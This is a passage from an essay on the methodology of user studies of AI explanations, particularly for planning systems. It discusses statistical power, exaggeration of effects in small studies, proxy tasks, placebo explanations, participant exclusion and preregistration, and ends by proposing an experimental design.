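Suppose an explanation really raises scores by d standard deviations, and researchers compare n people who see it with n people who don't. The measured difference varies by luck from one run of the experiment to the next, typically by √(2/n) standard deviations. It is significant at the 5 percent level, in a test that allows for effects in either direction, if it is at least 1.96 times that amount. For 80 percent of runs to pass this threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 times that amount higher,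 so d must equal 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives a handy approximation:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

An experiment of this size has 80 percent power, the usual target. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to d squared.

| People per group | Effect detected 80 percent of the time | A study of this size |
|---|---|---|
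| 30 | 0.72 | Madumal and colleagues (StarCraft) |
| 50 | 0.56 | Eifler and colleagues (each planning problem) |
| 65 | 0.49 | Fouilhé and colleagues (chat and menu) |

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.2 is small. None of these studies could reliably detect a small effect, which would take 393 people per group.

In the comparison of chat and menu, scores varied by about 4.4 points around each group's average, so an effect of 0.49 is about 2 points out of 27. The observed difference was 0.3 points. Few designers would care about a difference that small, and detecting it would take about 3,300 people per group.

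A within-person study needs 7.85/d² participants in total, where d is now the average difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation of participants' individual differences. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* had 30 participants, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.51.

Researchers rarely report such calculations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations. They found no justification for the sample size in 194 studies, and no power analysis in 111 of the 126 purely quantitative ones. Yet 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Peters and Carman were strict in this last count, including a paper if even one sentence used a phrase such as "users prefer", even if the paper was more careful elsewhere.

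### Reading the results of small studies

With 30 people per group, the chance of detecting a medium effect is 48 percent, according to *Meaningful Associations Redux*. A non-significant result is therefore 52 percent likely if the explanation has a medium benefit and 95 percent likely if it does nothing. Such a result should raise the odds that the explanation does nothing, rather than having a medium benefit, by a factor of less than two.

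Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, describes better ways to argue that an effect is absent or negligible. One is to report a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. For the chat, the interval ran from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two. Another is an equivalence test, which Shymanski used for satisfaction ratings. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether they can rule out a difference that large. Ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 69 people per group, even if the true difference is zero.

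*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* adds that two treatments almost never have exactly the same effect. The useful question is usually how large the difference is and which direction it goes in.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the true effect is 0.20, each group has 33 people, and the power is 13 percent. A result is significant only if the observed effect is above 0.49 or below −0.49, so every significant effect is at least twice the true size. On average, significant effects are about three times the true size, and 2 percent of them are in the wrong direction.

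The statisticians Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It falls as power rises, and is 1.58 with a true effect of 0.35 and 48 people per group. The exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance. If researchers publish only the significant ones, the average published effect will be too high. Altoè and colleagues cite a large project that repeated psychology experiments and found effects about half the original size on average.

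With 30 people per group, an observed effect has to be at least about 0.52 standard deviations to be significant. The gains in predicting the StarCraft agent's behavior may therefore be real but smaller than they look. Exaggeration is less plausible in the study by Singh and colleagues. Its groups had only 33 and 37 people, but 65 percent of answers were right with explanations, compared with 27 percent without.

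### Tasks that stand in for the real decision

Adding participants to a study doesn't help if they are doing the wrong task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, illustrated below with the family planner.

| Level | People and task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Parents plan their own weekends |
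| Human-grounded | People, simplified task | Crowd workers plan an invented afternoon |
| Functionally grounded | No people, a formal measure | A program counts the goals named in each explanation and favours short ones |

A proxy task is a simplified task that stands in for the real decision, so it belongs to the human-grounded level. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" for the formal measures.) Their examples of human-grounded tasks include choosing the better of two explanations and predicting a system's output. They recommend such tasks for general questions, such as which explanations people grasp under time pressure. They consider formal measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but accept that these measures may also suit immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They consider it an open problem which features of the real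 task a simplified one has to keep.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to the real one. A simulated AI judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given percentage of a meal. It was wrong about 6 of 24 meals. It explained each answer by showing four plates it considered similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Either could expose a mistake, as when the list for a plate of apples and beets included avocados and bacon.

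In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content of meals and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. Everyone who got explanations saw similar plates for half of the meals and ingredients for the other half.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
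|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task: predict the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Real task: judge the meal** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Judged by the prediction test alone, the two explanations were equally good. In the real task, people were significantly better at overruling a wrong AI when they saw similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists (p = 0.01), yet they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more.

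Similar plates also seem to have improved people's judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. With similar plates, people followed 78 percent of the AI's right answers and 37 percent of its wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. With ingredients, they followed 81 and 52 percent, for a d′ of about 0.8. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages. The overall benefit was small because the AI was usually right. People got about 74 percent of the meals right with plates and 73 percent with ingredients, while the AI alone got 75 percent.

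Oddly, participants in the proxy task preferred the better explanation. But the experiment would have given a researcher no reason to trust those preferences over the prediction scores, which were equal.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because people paid more attention to the explanations in the proxy task. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can judge a meal by accepting the AI's answer and ignoring the explanation. The team also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar plates, as people did in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for observing users, can change how they use an explanation.

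The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which is rare in this field. But the experiments differed in more than the task, since people in the prediction test knew the true fat content and earned $2, while people in the other experiment earned $5. The evidence that explanations improved accuracy is weaker. Accuracy was 74 percent with explanations and 68 percent with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.02), but only 19 people saw the answer alone, and the significance test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent.

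Many tests of explained agents resemble the prediction task, although judging meals is not planning. Better predictions in StarCraft show that people can learn from an explanation when the task makes them attend to it, but not that a busy user would read it. Results also vary between decision tasks. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that explanations improve people's decisions in some experiments and have no significant effect in others.

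### What planning researchers substitute, and why

The main planning experiments are all human-grounded. Goal-conflict explanations are meant for people who haven't fully decided what they want. A parent planning a family afternoon may care less about going to a match after learning that it rules out several other activities. But Eifler and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues gave every goal a fixed number of points, which Fouilhé and colleagues call a proxy for preferences. Crowd workers have no stake in an invented family's afternoon, so points and a bonus give them a reason to try, and the scores are easy to compare.

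Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that a program could find the highest-scoring plan once the points are fixed. They argue that participants still have to understand the conflicts to do well. That is reasonable, but because the points are fixed, the experiments test whether explanations help people pursue preferences they have been given, not whether explanations help people form their own.

Studies also use crowd workers instead of experts, because experts are hard to recruit for basic research with no immediate application and crowd workers make large groups possible. Fouilhé and colleagues expect experts to ask more complex questions and gain more from the chat, but they haven't tested this. They did base their six question types on interviews with future users of a planner at a manufacturing company, though the experiment itself wasn't tied to a real workplace.

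The problems are small because crowd workers give up on hard ones, but nobody needs an explanation if a problem is too easy. Eifler and colleagues say the range of suitable difficulty is narrow, and they used test runs to find it. They mostly chose conflicts among three or more goals, since people easily spot and remember pairs, and avoided goals involved in a large share of the conflicts. These choices left plenty for explanations to add, but in a real application the important conflicts may be obvious pairs that users already know.

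Fouilhé and colleagues simplified the work further. Participants saw only which goals each plan achieved, not the plans themselves, and they couldn't add goals. The team could therefore compute all the conflicts in advance, so answers came quickly. A parent who added a new activity to a working planner might have to wait for an answer.

### What each comparison isolates

The table shows what a difference in results means for four kinds of comparison group.

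| The comparison group gets | The difference shows the effect of |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The explanation as a whole, including its length and the impression that the system gives reasons |
| An empty explanation of the same length | The content |
| A bare verdict, such as "cooking won't fit" | The reason, beyond the answer |
| The same content in another format | The format |

Comparing people who receive an explanation with people who receive none helps designers decide whether to add one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends first testing some people without explanations, so that designers can choose information that adds to what people can already do. Such testing would also reveal tasks that are too easy, like the decisions in Anderson and colleagues' game that most of the control group predicted correctly.

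It matters whether a study compares explanations with a verdict alone, because people can benefit from an answer without using the reason for it. Eifler and colleagues' control group came close to this condition, since the planner told them whether the goals they had ticked were possible. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, by contrast, the explanations included a verdict that the comparison group hadn't seen when it decided.

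The case for empty explanations goes back to an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, although the app recommended a salad for lunch. The real explanations described how the app used her details to work out calories and nutrients. One empty explanation was that the app needed her details because "they are necessary for the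 algorithm".

| Explanation | Said they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With only a no-explanation group for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole rise in trust to the content of the real explanations. The results don't prove that empty explanations work as well as real ones, because a comparison between groups of 10 can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 1.25 or more. The empty version also made the persuasive claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Some of the empty texts were also much shorter than the real ones. A cleaner placebo would match the real explanations in length and make no claims about quality.

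Empty explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A real explanation could then look helpful just because the empty one it was compared with did harm. Adding a group that gets no explanation lets researchers tell whether the real explanation helped or the empty one hurt.

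Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones written by people. If a short note from another parent helps more than the planner's answer, the planner's explanations could still be improved.

### Removing people after random assignment

Removing people after random assignment can make the groups unequal if the explanation affects who is removed. Kumar and colleagues dropped 30 people who failed to make a first plan, but they did so before anyone saw an explanation, so this is unlikely to have favoured either version. Eifler and colleagues removed people who asked no questions, but only from the explanation group, which may have left that group with keener people.

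Excluding people who never tried their assigned tool can still bias a comparison when the same rule applies to both groups. Suppose that 95 of 100 people try an inviting chat and 80 of 100 try a dull menu, and researchers keep only those who tried their tool. The menu group loses its 20 least curious members and the chat group only 5, so the menu looks better than it is. Fouilhé and colleagues' filter could have hidden a benefit of chat in this way.

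Analysing everyone as originally assigned avoids this, and researchers can still estimate the benefit for people who use the explanations. If the explanation group scores 3 points higher overall and 75 percent of its members ask questions, the average benefit to those who ask is 3 / 0.75, or 4 points, assuming the question button does nothing for people who never press it. However, when a quarter of the group gets no benefit, the average effect shrinks by a quarter, so the study needs about 1.8 times as many people.

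### How often explanations meet people at all

Most explanation methods are never tested with users. A keyword search by Suh and colleagues found human evaluations in only 0.7 percent of explainable AI papers, and they argue that even if this count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7 percent. The true figure could be higher still. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. In another survey, by Wells and Bednarz, 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning did. A share between a fifth and a third is more believable than 0.7 percent.

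Existing evaluations are often limited. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report the number of participants. Some relied on two or three experts, and many mainly asked whether people found the system explainable.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, makes it harder to report only the favourable results. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on directions written by people, a topic close to planning. Fifty participants saw full maps and wrote messages to help a partner find a treasure. A language model turned each message into guidance for a simulated traveller, and the researchers scored the message by how quickly and reliably the traveller arrived. They then picked a good, a medium and a bad message for each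 of 24 maps.

Next, 150 people searched for the treasure with these messages, seeing only their immediate surroundings. Their paths were about 7.7 steps shorter than those of 50 people without messages, and each improvement in message quality, from bad to medium or medium to good, shortened paths by about 3.7 steps. The comparison with people without messages isn't randomised, because the team recruited them for a separate experiment. The comparison between good, medium and bad messages is stronger, because each person received all three kinds on different maps.

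Another 50 people rated the messages, and their ratings gave the same order as the behavioural results, unlike in the study of meals. The two may have agreed here because the raters could see the whole map and check where each message led, which people using a planner can seldom do.

Independent replications are scarce. Several teams have studied operators choosing between two recommended plans, but the same researchers were involved in all the main experiments on goal-conflict explanations.

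### A design that would test the whole chain

None of the planning experiments described so far measures all four steps from explanation to better decisions. The following one would.

Each participant judges 24 plans for family afternoons, 12 from a blue planner and 12 from a green one. Nine of the blue planner's plans and three of the green planner's are good, so half of all the plans are bad. Six of the bad plans are impossible, and the other six work but are worse than another available plan. Chakraborti and colleagues' rescue study had no impossible plans. Every mistake comes from an outdated fact. For example, a planner may use a closing time of five for a shop that now stays open until seven. All participants get a sheet of current facts, most irrelevant to any one plan.

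Chance decides which text a participant sees with the plans. For a plan that leaves out cooking, the four versions are:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Plan only | None |
| Bare verdict | Cooking doesn't fit. |
| Empty explanation | Cooking doesn't fit because the planner found no way to add it to this plan. |
| Full explanation | Cooking doesn't fit because the match ends at six and the shop closes at five. |

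The planner has no information about which of its facts are outdated, so the text is worded equally confidently for good and bad plans and never identifies the bad ones. The full explanation omits the outdated fact in four of the 12 bad plans, because real explanations won't cover every mistake.

| Step | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | Answers about what would have to change for cooking to fit |
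| Understanding the task and the planners | With the texts gone, which new combinations of goals are possible and what each planner would propose |
| Trust that matches reliability | Forecasts of how many of each planner's next 12 plans will be good (ideally about 9 and 3) |
| Better decisions | Minutes saved by accepting or rejecting the 24 plans, and the shares of good and bad plans accepted |

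Participants make their decisions before answering questions about the explanations, because those questions could make them study the explanations more than they otherwise would. They learn their results only at the end, so they have to base their forecasts on their judgment of the plans. Researchers could run a pilot without explanations and replace any afternoons that nearly everyone judges correctly.

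A study could reasonably aim to detect an effect size of 0.4, close to the 0.43 reported for transparency in experiments on recommended plans. The basic formula gives 98 people per group. But comparing the full explanation with three other groups takes three tests, which raises the risk of a false positive. Requiring p below 0.0167 for each comparison corrects for this and raises the number to 131 per group. Recruiting 150 per group, 600 in all, allows for dropouts. At the rates Eifler and colleagues paid, this would cost at most £4,500 plus the recruitment website's fees.

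The researchers would preregister minutes saved as the main outcome and include everyone who finishes, however little they read. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a software framework for experiments on AI explanations, has a checklist for this kind of planning, with questions about budget, target population and exact criteria for taking part.

If the full explanation did no better than the empty one, its content probably didn't help. If people learned more about the conflicts but saved no more time, their understanding would have improved but not their decisions. Gains in all four outcomes still wouldn't prove that each step caused the next, because a text that identifies the outdated fact can improve a decision directly. The four bad plans with less helpful explanations are useful here because people can catch the mistakes in those plans only by applying what they have learned or by checking the plan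 themselves.

A second study could drop the invented families and have parents plan their own next Saturday, with their own goals and no points. They would get either full explanations or verdicts alone. About 126 parents, 63 per group, would be enough to detect a medium effect. A week later, the parents would report which parts of the plan they had followed and what they would have done differently.
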